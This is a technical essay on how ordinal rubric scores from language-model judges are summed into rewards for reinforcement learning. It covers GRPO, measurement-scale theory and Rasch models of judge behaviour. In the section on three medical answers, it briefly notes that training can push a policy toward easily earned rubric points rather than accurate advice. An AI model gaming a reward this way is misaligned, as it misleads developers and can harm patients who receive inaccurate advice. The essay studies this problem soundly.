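# Measurement problems in summing ordinal rubric scores into a single reward

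## How rubric scores become a reward

A rubric is a written list of criteria for judging an answer, usually with a weight for each. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2026), a survey of rubric methods in AI, traces the practice to educational assessment, where examiners gave separate marks for separate qualities so that one overall impression would not influence every mark. Developers now use rubrics to grade language models and, increasingly, to train them. A second language model, called the judge, receives the question, the answer and a criterion, such as "recommends a safe dose", and returns a score for that criterion. A formula then adds the scores into a single number.

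A summed rubric score can serve as a benchmark result, as in HealthBench, which compares models on 5,000 clinical conversations using criteria written by physicians. It can also serve as a reward, which reinforcement learning increases by making the model being trained, called the policy, more likely to give high-scoring answers. Reinforcement learning has worked best in mathematics and programming, where software can check the final result or run tests. Software can't check advice to a worried parent in this way, so rubrics serve as a substitute. Adding up the scores involves unstated assumptions, and whether the total measures the quality of the advice depends on them.

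### From verdicts to a number

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, released about 20,000 medical questions with a rubric for each, which a language model wrote from reference answers. One question concerns a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis, an excess of acid in the blood: how much sodium bicarbonate should he receive in the first four hours? Suppose an answer works out the full requirement of 780 milliequivalents (mEq) from the patient's data, recommends about 150 for the first four hours, and stops there, with no reason for the smaller dose and no warning. The judge would return these verdicts:

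| Criterion (shortened) | Weight | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct bicarbonate formula | 5 | yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | yes |
| Explains why treatment starts with a partial correction | 4 | no |
| Shows the calculation, then notes the adjusted dose | 3 | yes |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | yes |
| Interprets the base deficit as severe acidosis | 2 | no |
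| Does not mention the risks of rapid overcorrection | −1 | yes |

Write w_i for the weight of criterion i, and s_i for its score, 1 for yes and 0 for no. The reward is the normalised weighted sum:

R = (sum of w_i s_i) / (sum of the positive w_i)

Here the numerator is 5 + 5 + 3 + 3 − 1 = 15 and the denominator is 22, so R is 0.68. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of rubric training in medicine and other fields, calls this formula the standard choice. But the table of nineteen published methods in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) also includes learned rules, products of step scores and several others.

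The last criterion in the table describes a fault, so a "yes" subtracts a point. The denominator includes only positive weights, so a complete and faultless answer scores exactly 1. If penalties outweigh credits, the usual formula sets the score to 0, so a bad answer can tie with a much worse one. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source grading framework, uses the same formula and adds a rule for rubrics made up only of penalties, under which the score starts at 1 and falls in proportion to the penalties that apply. Negative criteria are common. In *ARES* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2026), about 26 per cent of the 1.1 million criteria generated for training carry a negative weight.

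The reward for the same answer varies with the convention used. The formula in Gunjal and colleagues' paper divides by the sum of all the weights, including negative ones, which raises the bicarbonate answer's reward to 15/21, or 0.71. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) rewrites each fault as a criterion for avoiding it, with a positive weight. The answer then earns 16 of 23 points, or 0.70. Li and colleagues leave out the denominator, so the reward is 15.

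In their own experiments, Gunjal and colleagues worded the faults positively and replaced the numerical weights with a fixed value for each label: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls, their term for common errors. Under that scheme, the same seven verdicts give 3.4 out of 5.3, or 0.64. The warning about overcorrection, which had the smallest weight in the rubric, now counts almost as much as the correct dose.

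### Explicit and implicit aggregation

Gunjal and colleagues call all of this *explicit aggregation*. The judge scores each criterion separately, and a formula combines the scores. In their alternative, *implicit aggregation*, the judge receives the question, the answer and the whole rubric with its labels, and gives one overall rating from 1 to 10, which they rescale to between 0 and 1. The instructions tell the judge to consider the criteria "holistically" and to give a lower score to an answer that violates several of them. The judge has to decide how much lower, and how far a strong explanation makes up for a missing dose.

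In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, implicit aggregation, in which the judge weighs the rubric's criteria itself and gives a single rating from 1 to 10, did best overall. It beat a judge with no rubric by up to 31 per cent, in relative terms, on HealthBench. Gunjal and colleagues say fixed weighted sums offer more control but may be brittle, and they leave the choice to practitioners. That caution seems right, because the main comparison rests on one small policy, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and evaluation. Implicit aggregation also doesn't solve the underlying problem, since the judge still trades accuracy against clarity, at rates nobody can see, and the training algorithm still treats the rating as a quantity.

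### What a score looks like

Many current training rubrics use plain yes/no verdicts. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* describes the criterion score as "usually a binary score", and the experiments in *Rubrics as Rewards* and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* use binary scores too. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 return one yes/no verdict for every pairing of answer and criterion. Binary verdicts are easy to add up but coarse, as Shan and Shao note. Yazdani and colleagues also point out that two answers can get the same total while passing quite different criteria.

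Some training systems allow partial credit. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, train models that answer questions about images. Software checks the criteria it can, and the judge scores the rest 0, 0.5 or 1. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) likewise calls for criteria that a judge can answer with yes, part or no. In both cases, someone has decided where the middle verdict lies between the other two.

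Longer rating scales are familiar from evaluation. Wolfe's introduction to the subject, *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, gives the 1-to-5 scale as a typical format for a judge that grades one answer at a time. *Writer-R1* (2026) uses a multi-level format in training for creative writing, with several score intervals for each quality and a description of the performance that belongs in each. Autorubric also accepts graded criteria, and requires the rubric's writer to assign every level an explicit number between 0 and 1. Four of the six criteria in Autorubric's own chatbot test set are graded: satisfaction, helpfulness, naturalness and specificity.

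A newer approach skips the written verdict and uses the judge's probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word before writing it, so software can read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" directly. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) subtract the logarithm of the "No" probability from that of the "Yes" probability. A positive result means the judge leans towards yes. They compare three ways of entering this number in the sum: unchanged, reduced to 0 or 1, or converted into a probability. The same judgement, with a difference of 2, would enter as 2, 1 or about 0.88. The number reflects how confident the judge is that the answer meets the criterion, not how well the answer meets it.

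Xie and colleagues trained a policy on similar probabilities, which they obtained by fitting a small classifier to the internal activations of a judge with 1.7 billion parameters. The policy's rubric score on science questions rose from 0.232 to 0.643, compared with 0.594 for a policy trained on the yes/no verdicts of a judge with 8 billion parameters. The result shows that probabilities can work as a reward, but it leaves open whether they work better than verdicts, because the judges differed in more than their output format. The classifier had learned from labels that GPT-4o supplied.

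### How training uses the reward

Most of these experiments train the policy with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question the policy writes a group of answers, 16 in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues and 64 in *DeepSeekMath*. GRPO takes each answer's reward R, subtracts the group's mean reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. The result, (R − mean) / standard deviation, is called the advantage, and every word of the answer shares it. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. An older method, PPO, trains a second network, often about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves much of that computation.

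Because each answer is compared only with others to the same question, adding a constant to all the rewards in a group, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, does not change the advantages. The training update is therefore the same whether scores are divided by 22, by 21 or not at all. Recoding a fault as its avoidance also leaves the update unchanged, as long as no answer in the group hits the floor at 0. These choices do matter for a benchmark, which averages scores over many questions. Replacing the weights 5, 4, 3 and 2 with label values can affect training, because it can change which answer scores higher.

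Dividing by the standard deviation removes information about how widely the rewards are spread, so three answers with rewards of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 receive the same advantages as three with 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that this step favours questions on which the answers vary little, and mentions a proposal to drop it. A small difference between two rubric totals can therefore affect the policy as much as a large one, so a small error in the sum can have a large effect on training.

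### Three answers to one question

A judge rates three answers to a medical question from 1 to 5 on accuracy, completeness and clarity. The three criteria have equal weights.

| Answer | Accuracy | Completeness | Clarity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 4 | 11 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 5 | 12 |

Answer A is medically accurate but incomplete and awkwardly written. Answer C covers everything in clear prose but contains serious errors. C scores three points lower than A on accuracy, three higher on completeness and two higher on clarity, so its total is two points higher. Ranking the answers by total score reverses their order by accuracy.

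GRPO turns the totals into advantages of about −1.22 for A, 0 for B and +1.22 for C. The update makes answers like C more likely and answers like A less likely. Converting the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 changes the rewards to 0.58, 0.67 and 0.75 but does not change the advantages. Using unevenly spaced numbers for the same five levels, however, could give B the highest reward. Over many questions, these updates can push a policy towards the points that are easy to earn, a failure that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports from medical training.

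The arithmetic is correct, and C may not be the worst answer. An accuracy rating of 2 could reflect a few slips in background detail or a dangerous dose, but the sum is the same in both cases.

Treating a total score of 12 as better than a 10 assumes three things. First, the steps within a criterion are equal, so moving from 2 to 3 on accuracy is worth as much as moving from 4 to 5. This assumption isn't needed for a yes/no criterion, which has only one step. Second, units are comparable across criteria, so a point of accuracy can be counted the same as a point of clarity. Third, trade-offs are fixed, so a point of completeness makes up for a lost point of accuracy whether the answer is nearly perfect or already unsafe.

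## Ordinal scales and what addition assumes

A judge that rates an answer 4 for accuracy ranks it above answers rated 3 and below those rated 5. Whether it makes sense to add such ratings depends on whether they show more than this order, such as the size of the gaps between answers. Psychologists and statisticians have argued about this since the 1940s, mostly over questionnaires and test scores, and most of their arguments apply directly to rubrics.

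In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science asked a committee of scientists whether anyone could measure human sensation. After seven years of debate, its members still disagreed. One of them held that a numerical law about sensations means nothing until somebody explains what it is to add one sensation to another. The committee's test case was a loudness scale that Stevens, a Harvard psychologist, had helped to build. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) replied that there are several kinds of measurement and that each permits different arithmetic.

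### Four kinds of scale

Stevens classified scales by how much their numbers can change without any loss of information. A change that loses nothing is an admissible relabelling.

| Scale | What the numbers carry | Admissible relabelling | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | identity | any that keeps different things distinct | numbers on football shirts |
| Ordinal | order | any that keeps the order | hardness of minerals |
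| Interval | order and equal differences | multiply by a positive constant, then add any constant | temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | order, equal differences and equal ratios | multiply by a positive constant | length |

Temperature shows how the classification works. The rise from 10°C to 20°C equals the rise from 20°C to 30°C, and the two rises are also equal in Fahrenheit. But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50, and 68 is not twice 50.

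A rubric might have five descriptions of accuracy, from "dangerous errors" to "no errors". If the descriptions establish only an order, the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 record the judge's verdict as faithfully as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. By Stevens's quick check, a scale is not an interval scale if it still serves its purpose after someone squares all its values. The relabelling here happens after the judge has chosen a level, but *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) found that renumbering the levels the judge sees changes the verdicts, even when the definitions stay the same.

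Measurement theorists later turned Stevens's idea into a test for statements. A statement is *meaningful* if its truth or falsity stays the same under every admissible relabelling of the scales it mentions. Fisher (2004), in *Ordinal vs. Ratio Revisited Again*, traces this definition to work by Patrick Suppes and Joseph Zinnes, whose *Basic Measurement Theory* (1963) has a section on the problem. "Answer A is more accurate than answer C" passes because it stays true whatever increasing numbers stand for the levels. "A leads C on accuracy by as much as C leads A on completeness" fails if the scales are ordinal, because both leads are 3 points in the usual numbering but can differ in another. A meaningful statement can still be false, as "C is more accurate than A" is here.

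When ratings are ordinal, which group has the higher average often depends on the numbers assigned to the ratings. Fisher repeats an example from the measurement theorist Fred Roberts, in which one group has ratings of 4, 4 and 4, and another has 5, 4 and 1. The first group has the higher average, 4 against 3.33. Roberts then replaces the numbers 1 to 5 with 3, 20, 50, 100 and 200, which keeps their order. The averages become 100 and 101, so the second group is ahead. The two groups' medians are equal under both numberings.

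### The argument against adding

Applied to rubrics, the case against sums has four premises.

1. The scores on each criterion carry only order.
2. Any other numbers in the same order therefore represent the judge's verdicts equally well.
3. A conclusion follows from the verdicts only if it holds for every equally good choice of numbers.
4. The ranking of answers by total score changes with the choice of numbers.

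The verdicts alone therefore do not support the ranking. *Against Prohibition* (Larroulet Philippi, 2022) explains why the argument needs the third premise, then attacks the way methodologists use the argument. Without that premise, people could draw contradictory conclusions from the same measurements. Two developers could assign different numbers to the same verdicts and train their policies towards opposite answers, without either making an arithmetic mistake.

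The ranking can change, as it does for the three medical answers from the previous section. Answer A is rated 5 for accuracy, 2 for completeness and 3 for clarity. On the same criteria, B is rated 3, 4 and 4, and C is rated 2, 5 and 5.

| Numbers for levels 1 to 5 | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on all criteria | 10 | 11 | 12 | C |
| 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 on all criteria | 38 | 41 | 54 | C |
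| 0, 1, 6, 7, 8 on all criteria | 15 | 20 | 17 | B |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 on accuracy, 1 to 5 elsewhere | 13 | 11 | 12 | A |

Every row keeps the order of the levels. Squaring the numbers doesn't change the ranking of the answers, so finding that the ranking survives one renumbering proves little. The numbers 0, 1, 6, 7, 8 put a large step between levels 2 and 3, which favors B, the only answer with no score below level 3. Raising the top accuracy level from 5 to 8 puts A first. GRPO would then give A an advantage of +1.22, compared with −1.22 under the original numbers, and B an advantage of −1.22.

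Suppose all three criteria share one set of numbers, and let v(k) be the number given to level k. C's total exceeds A's by v(5) − v(3), which is always positive, so no shared relabelling can put A above C. B overtakes C when v(3) − v(2) is more than twice v(5) − v(4). A wins in the last row only because accuracy has its own numbers there. Ordinal scales allow this because ordering the levels of each criterion does not fix the size of accuracy's steps relative to clarity's. The same problem occurs in ordinary marking. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) describes a 100-point writing rubric in which equal point differences on different groups of criteria do not represent equally fine judgements.

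Relabelling an ordinal scale becomes a problem when its scores are summed with others. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) starts from the fact that any increasing transformation of a single reward preserves its ranking of answers. When several rewards are added, the choice of transformation determines what the total means. The paper uses a logarithmic transformation, which makes the sum correspond to the probability that an answer is good in every respect.

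### What survives every relabelling

Some comparisons need no assumption about the size of the steps between levels. Suppose answer D gets 4 for accuracy, 4 for completeness and 5 for clarity. It is at least as good as B on every criterion and better on two, so D *dominates* B. D's total is then higher under any positive weights and any numbering that keeps the levels in order, because each of its terms is at least as large as the matching term in B's total and two are larger. The same rule applies to faults with negative weights if avoiding the fault counts as the better level.

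If each criterion can have its own numbers, one answer is sure to outscore another only when it dominates it. When each of two answers leads on some criterion, widening the steps on a criterion where one of them leads will eventually put that answer ahead. None of A, B and C dominates another, which is why the table could show each of them winning under different numbers.

Dominance becomes rarer as a rubric gains criteria. If scores on different criteria were unrelated and never tied, one of two answers would dominate the other a quarter of the time with three criteria, and about one time in 64 with seven. Real scores tend to rise and fall together, and yes/no scores often tie, so the true rate should be higher. But order alone still won't rank many pairs of answers. Dominance also doesn't show how far ahead the better answer is, which affects GRPO's advantages in any group of more than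 two answers.

### Why yes/no scores move the problem into the weights

A yes/no criterion has one step, so its steps can't be unequal. Any relabelling replaces 0 with some number a and 1 with a larger number b, and so turns the score s into a + (b − a)s. That is a linear change, the kind an interval scale allows. For a whole rubric with weights w_i, the new total is

(sum of w_i a_i) + (sum of w_i (b_i − a_i) s_i)

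The first part is the same for every answer to the question, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The second part replaces each weight w_i with w_i (b_i − a_i). Relabelling a yes/no criterion is therefore the same as changing its weight, so justifying the total requires justifying the weights.

Current benchmarks usually mark each criterion pass or fail and add up the weights of the passes. *LifeSearch* (2026), which tests research agents on everyday and professional tasks, does this with weights that annotators chose to reflect relative importance. If one answer meets a criterion of weight 5 and another meets two criteria of weight 3, the second wins by 6 to 5. Subtracting 2 from every weight keeps their order and the differences between them, but now the first answer wins by 3 to 2. Only multiplying every weight by the same positive factor always preserves the ranking of answers, so the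 weights must form a ratio scale, with a genuine zero. Labels such as "essential" and "important" supply only an order, and the numbers that Gunjal and colleagues assigned to them were one choice among many.

Splitting a graded criterion into yes/no questions still requires a choice about how far apart the levels are. *ODRPO* (Patel, Wang and Dhillon, 2026) turns a judge's rating from 1 to 10 into a series of thresholds, asking whether the rating is at least 1, at least 2, and so on. The number of yeses equals the rating. Each threshold's weight is the size of the step up to it, so weighting all the thresholds equally assumes equal steps. Patel and colleagues use thresholds to limit the damage from noisy ratings, and they compute a separate advantage for each one. They also try weights that emphasise thresholds which about half of the policy's answers pass. These weights change during training,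 and so does the effective spacing of the scale.

### Why training needs equal steps even on one criterion

Order is enough to pick the best of several answers on a single criterion. Training needs more than order, because a policy's answers vary between attempts and training raises their average reward. Order alone doesn't determine whether a policy that always earns a 3 is better than one that earns a 1 half the time and a 5 the other half.

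| Numbers for levels 1 to 5 | Average, always 3 | Average, half 1 and half 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0, 1, 6, 7, 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 | 3 | 4.5 |

The steady policy has the higher average exactly when the gap from 1 to 3 is larger than the gap from 3 to 5. If the criterion is the accuracy of medical advice, the choice is between consistently mediocre advice and an even chance of excellent or dangerous advice. The order of the levels isn't enough to determine which policy is better. Similarly, Lumley (2025) notes in *Ordinal data* that dying is clearly worse than having a heart attack, but that this order doesn't determine how many heart attacks would be as bad as one death.

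The effect appears in a single GRPO update on a group of three answers rated 1, 3 and 5. With equal steps between ratings, the answers get advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22, so the update doesn't directly push the middle answer's probability up or down. If the five ratings are instead scored as 0, 1, 6, 7 and 8, the middle answer's advantage is +0.39, which makes it more likely, and if they are scored as 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8, its advantage is −0.34, which makes it less likely.

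Developers choose which numbers to assign to a judge's ratings. *CoRPO* (2025) compared a judge scale with the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 against one with whole numbers from 0 to 10. On tasks like those in training, the mean score over 16 attempts was 0.56 with the four-value scale and 0.37 with the longer one. On the four-value scale, the step from −1 to 1 is twice as large as the other two, so crossing the middle raises the reward more than any other one-level improvement. The comparison shows that the coding of a rating can matter a great deal, but it can't separate the effect of the uneven spacing from the effect of having fewer levels.

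One policy has a higher average than another under every relabelling exactly when its share of answers at or below each level is never larger than the other's, and is smaller for at least one level. Economists call this first-order stochastic dominance. Larroulet Philippi illustrates it with American survey data from the 1970s. In the highest income group, 4 per cent of people were "not very happy" and 41 per cent were "fairly happy" or less, against 13 per cent and 68 per cent in the lowest. The richer group therefore has the higher average happiness score whatever increasing numbers stand for the answers. Neither of the two policies above meets the condition, because the steady one has fewer answers at level 1 but more at or below level 3. On a single yes/no criterion, the policy with the higher pass rate always meets it.

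Lumley concludes that anyone who treats data as strictly ordinal must either justify a model that guarantees stochastic dominance or accept that most comparisons of two groups have no answer.

### Ranks are numbers too

One apparent way around this problem is to keep only the order of the rewards. *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) does this for rewards from models trained on pairwise human preferences, on the grounds that these rewards show which answer is better more reliably than they show how much better it is. The best answer in a group gets an advantage of 2, the worst gets −2, and the rest get evenly spaced values in between. In experiments on summarising and chat, this generally produced better policies than GRPO and reached the same quality in fewer steps.

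The method makes the update independent of the scale of the final reward. If that reward is a rubric total, however, the answers are ranked after their scores are added, so the ranking still depends on the numbers assigned to the rubric levels. Answers A, B and C would receive −2, 0 and 2 under the original numbers and 2, −2 and 0 after the change to the top accuracy level. The even spacing also assumes that the steps between ranks are equal. *InfAlign* (2024) similarly converts each reward into its percentile among a reference model's answers. The result is the same under any increasing relabelling of the rewards, but equal steps in percentile represent equal shares of the reference model's output, which need not be equal steps in quality.

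Lumley points out that rank tests do arithmetic on ranks, so they are not strictly ordinal methods. In *Laws and Orders*, Lumley (2025) uses a set of unusual dice to show that these tests can also produce circular rankings. For example, on a scale from 1 to 9, one policy might earn 2, 4 or 9, a second 1, 6 or 8, and a third 3, 5 or 7, each with equal probability. All three average 5, but the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each five times in nine. A developer who relied on head-to-head wins could replace each policy with a "better" one and end up with the original policy.

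Lumley also draws on the theory of rational choice, which holds that anyone who chooses consistently between uncertain prospects behaves as if the outcomes had numerical values. A training method that trades a chance of a 5 against a risk of a 1 therefore assigns numbers to the levels, whether or not anyone wrote them down. The practical question is whether the developer can justify those numbers.

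### Lord's football numbers

The best-known attack on Stevens is a two-page comic story that the psychometrician Frederic Lord published in 1953. A professor who feels guilty about averaging students' grades retires and sells shirt numbers to the university's football teams from a vending machine. The first-year players complain that the second-years laugh at their low numbers. A statistician compares the first-years' average with the average for the whole machine and finds that so low a result is very unlikely to be chance. The professor objects that shirt numbers are only names, so nobody may average them. The statistician answers that the arithmetic works the same way wherever the numbers came from, and invites the professor to draw more samples. Hardly any have so low an average, and the professor concludes that somebody tampered with the machine.

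Averaging nominal numbers seems to have produced a sensible result, which should be impossible if Stevens was right. Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009), in *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*, argue that this puzzle depends on a hidden premise, that the statistician's conclusion is about the players. The shirt numbers are nominal as names for players, but the statistician uses them to draw a conclusion about the machine's bias towards low numbers. That bias can be measured in equal steps, because mixing the output of two machines in equal parts gives a machine whose average lies exactly halfway between theirs. The average is therefore an interval measure of the bias, and Stevens's rule allows it.

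A rubric total can be a good measure of one thing and a poor measure of another. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces a later table of Stevens's scales, which lists counts as ratio scales and raw scores as ordinal ones. The number of criteria an answer meets is a count, with a true zero and equal steps. When used to measure quality, the same number may only rank answers, and it may not even rank them correctly.

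*Measured Inference* (Mayo-Wilson, 2025) bases a middle position on this distinction. In one example, a chief executive asks 50 employees to rate their satisfaction with the company's harassment policy from 1 to 7. The men average 3.2, the women 2.1, and a standard test finds the difference significant. The test shows, without any theory of measurement, that the two groups gave different responses. To conclude that the men are more satisfied, the executive needs a further assumption that links the responses to the attitude. Similarly, rubric scores can show that a model earns more points from a particular judge, but the conclusion that it gives better medical advice needs support from outside the scores.

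### Does the scale type depend on the question?

Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, go further and deny that data have a fixed scale type. In their example, people correctly treat the same raffle number as a name, a count and an order. The organisers of a reception numbered raffle tickets from 1 in order of arrival, and ticket 126 won. One guest treated the number as a name when she checked it against her own ticket, and as a count when she remarked that there didn't seem to be 126 people in the room. One of the authors, who held ticket 56, treated it as an order when he realised that he had come too early to win.

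Velleman and Wilkinson also cite the statistician John Tukey, who considered it dangerous to treat scale types as absolute. An instrument with small calibration errors has steps that are not exactly equal, but treating its readings as only a ranking would discard most of their information. Velleman and Wilkinson object mainly on practical grounds. Analysts often learn something useful from a supposedly forbidden calculation, so they should explore the data freely and check afterwards whether the conclusion requires a believable scale. Stevens was less strict than many of his followers, and wrote that averages of ordinal data are "in error" to the extent that the steps are unequal. He even allowed such averages a "pragmatic sanction" because they often lead to fruitful results.

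This is good advice for data analysis, but it transfers badly to training. An analyst who finds a surprising average can stop and ask what produced it. Training uses the totals at every update, usually without anyone checking whether a particular difference should count. The policy also changes in response to its scores, while survey respondents don't change when someone averages their answers. The fact that uneven steps have rarely mattered in surveys is therefore weak evidence that they rarely matter in rewards.

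The same paper contains another defence that suits training better. The social scientist Louis Guttman argued that researchers need a loss function, which specifies how bad each kind of error is, rather than permission to calculate. On this view, a developer can decide that moving from 2 to 3 counts as much as moving from 4 to 5, and that decision defines the goal of training. This answers the objection that the numbers are arbitrary, provided the developer really considers the two improvements equally valuable. A developer who uses 1 to 5 out of habit has not made that decision, but the policy will still learn from the equal spacing.

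### Scales between ordinal and interval

The weakest premise in the case against summing scores is that they carry only order. Larroulet Philippi disputes it using the textbook example of an ordinal scale, the hardness scale that the mineralogist Friedrich Mohs devised in the nineteenth century. Mohs ranked ten minerals by which scratches which, but he also tested many specimens with a file, noting their resistance and the noise they made, and chose minerals that seemed fairly evenly spaced. Textbooks describe only the scratch ranking. Later instruments largely confirmed his spacing. Each step is roughly 60 per cent larger than the one before, except for the last, which is much larger, as Mohs knew.

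Partial knowledge of this sort can be enough to compare averages. For example, one set of minerals might have hardness 1, 2, 3 and 8, and another 2, 2, 3 and 3. Both sets contain a 2 and a 3, which cancel out, leaving 1 and 8 against 2 and 3. The first set is harder on average unless the step from 1 to 2 is larger than the five steps from 3 to 8 combined, which we can rule out without assuming that the steps are equal.

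By the same method, the three medical answers keep their original order of C, B, A if all criteria share one set of steps and no step is as much as twice the size of another. This assumption is much weaker than assuming equal steps, but it excludes the case in which accuracy has larger steps than the other criteria. If the steps within each criterion are even, A ranks first once a step of accuracy is worth more than about 1.7 steps of completeness or clarity. The ranking therefore also depends on how the scales compare with one another, which can't be determined from the spacing within each scale.

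In *On Measurement Scales* (2021), Larroulet Philippi describes a class of scales between ordinal and interval, on which each step is known to be no larger than the one below it. Medical accuracy might be such a scale, if removing a dangerous error matters more than polishing a good answer. On that assumption, the developer can conclude without knowing the exact step sizes that the policy that always earns a 3 does at least as well on average as the one that alternates between 1 and 5.

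Larroulet Philippi also treats this as a matter of degree. Suppose a researcher starts out undecided about whether group X is better on average than group Y, and the computed averages favour X. If the researcher is 80 per cent confident that the steps are even enough for the comparison to hold, and has no other source of doubt, they should be 80 per cent confident that X is better on average. A blanket ban on averages would discard that evidence. GRPO has the opposite problem, because its formula has no term for this doubt and the update is the same at 80 per cent confidence as at 100.

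Larroulet Philippi concedes that the ban holds when a scale carries only order, nothing more is known about its steps, and neither of the groups being compared dominates the other. So the case for adding graded rubric scores depends on evidence about the particular scale. Mohs worked on his scale with a file and a large collection of minerals. For a rubric with five short descriptions of accuracy, the comparable work is to find out how a judge uses the levels and how much better the answers at each level are than those at the level below.

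## Do judges' scores have equal steps?

To find out how evenly a judge spaces its levels, a developer needs something to compare them with. Test designers had the same problem with examiners' marks and survey answers. They treat each rating as evidence about a quality that nobody can observe directly, and use many ratings to estimate how much of that quality each level requires. Psychologists call this approach item response modeling, and the simplest models come from the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch.

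### A hidden quality and its thresholds

Suppose several judges rate many answers on several criteria. The many-facet Rasch model, which Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, apply to language models, gives each answer n a quality θ_n, each criterion i a difficulty δ_i, each judge j a severity α_j, and each level k a threshold τ_k. For any level and the one below it,

log(probability of level k / probability of level k − 1) = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k

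The odds of the higher level rise with a better answer and fall with a harder criterion, a stricter judge or a higher threshold. When the right-hand side is 0, the two levels are equally likely. Raising quality by one unit, called a logit, multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, propose the same model for leaderboards and note that it doesn't assume evenly spaced thresholds.

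In this example, an accuracy scale from 1 to 5 has thresholds at −2, −1, 0 and 3, and the criterion's difficulty and the judge's severity are both 0.

| Rating | Range of quality where this rating is the most likely | Width in logits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | below −2 | unlimited |
| 2 | −2 to −1 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 to 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 to 3 | 3 |
| 5 | above 3 | unlimited |

An answer of quality 1 gets a 3 with probability 0.24, a 4 with probability 0.64 and a 5 with probability 0.09. Improving an answer's quality from −1 to 0 raises its average rating from 2.51 to 3.26, but improving it from 1 to 2 raises the average only from 3.78 to 4.14. A policy trained on these ratings would receive about twice as much reward for the first improvement as for the second, although both raise quality by one logit.

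A judge with severity 1 rates an answer of quality 1 as the first judge would rate an answer of quality 0. Both judges give the better of two answers the higher average rating, but answers of quality 0 and 1 differ by about half a point with the first judge and by three quarters of a point with the stricter one.

Logits measure how much a difference between answers changes a judge's odds of giving a higher score, not how much the difference matters. A judge may reliably notice a change in wording that makes no difference to a patient. The model can show that a judge's score levels are unevenly spaced, but the developer still has to decide how much each improvement matters.

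### Thresholds out of order

Sachdeva and Boudol fitted the model to ratings from nine language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B. The language models rated up to 5,990 social media comments on ten questions about hate speech, nine of which had five ordered responses. "Strongly agree" should have a higher threshold than "agree", and so on down the scale. The thresholds were in order for the questions on sentiment, respect, humiliation and attack. The questions on insult and status each had one step out of order. The thresholds for dehumanisation, violence and genocide followed no overall order.

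When thresholds are out of order, at least one level is never the most likely rating. Suppose the threshold for level 3 is 1 and the threshold for level 4 is 0. A 3 is then more likely than a 2 only if the answer's quality is above 1, and more likely than a 4 only if its quality is below 0. No answer meets both conditions, so 3 is never the most likely rating. Summing the scores still counts the move from 2 to 4 as two equal steps.

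The nine models mostly agreed on these questions. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.758 for violence and 0.723 for dehumanisation, but only 0.547 for genocide. High agreement doesn't show that a scale works, because judges that misuse the middle levels in the same way will also agree. Developers often report agreement as their main evidence for a judge.

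Human annotators had trouble with the same questions. When the hate speech collection's creators built their own scale, they had already reduced all three, and the question on status, to two responses each. So the questions are probably partly at fault, since a comment usually either calls for mass killing or doesn't. The disorder had a limited effect on the overall ranking. After Sachdeva and Boudol merged the responses as the human scale required, the comment scores from the language models' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.916 with those from the human ratings.

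A judge's severity also varied by question. In 30 of the 90 pairings of model and question, the ratings differed significantly from what the model's overall severity predicted. The language models were generally stricter than expected about calling a comment violent or genocidal and more lenient than expected about calling it hate speech. Reversing the order of the questions also cut GPT-OSS 120B's odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring ratings by a factor of 1.84. These results come from comments on one sensitive subject, so they show that such faults occur but not how common they are in rubrics for model answers.

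### Right order, wrong size

A judge can rank answers correctly and still give them the wrong scores. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, give the example of a worker with paralegal experience who rates five case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, where 7 or more means usable without edits. A judge that rates them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 reproduces the worker's order but rejects all three summaries that the worker would use.

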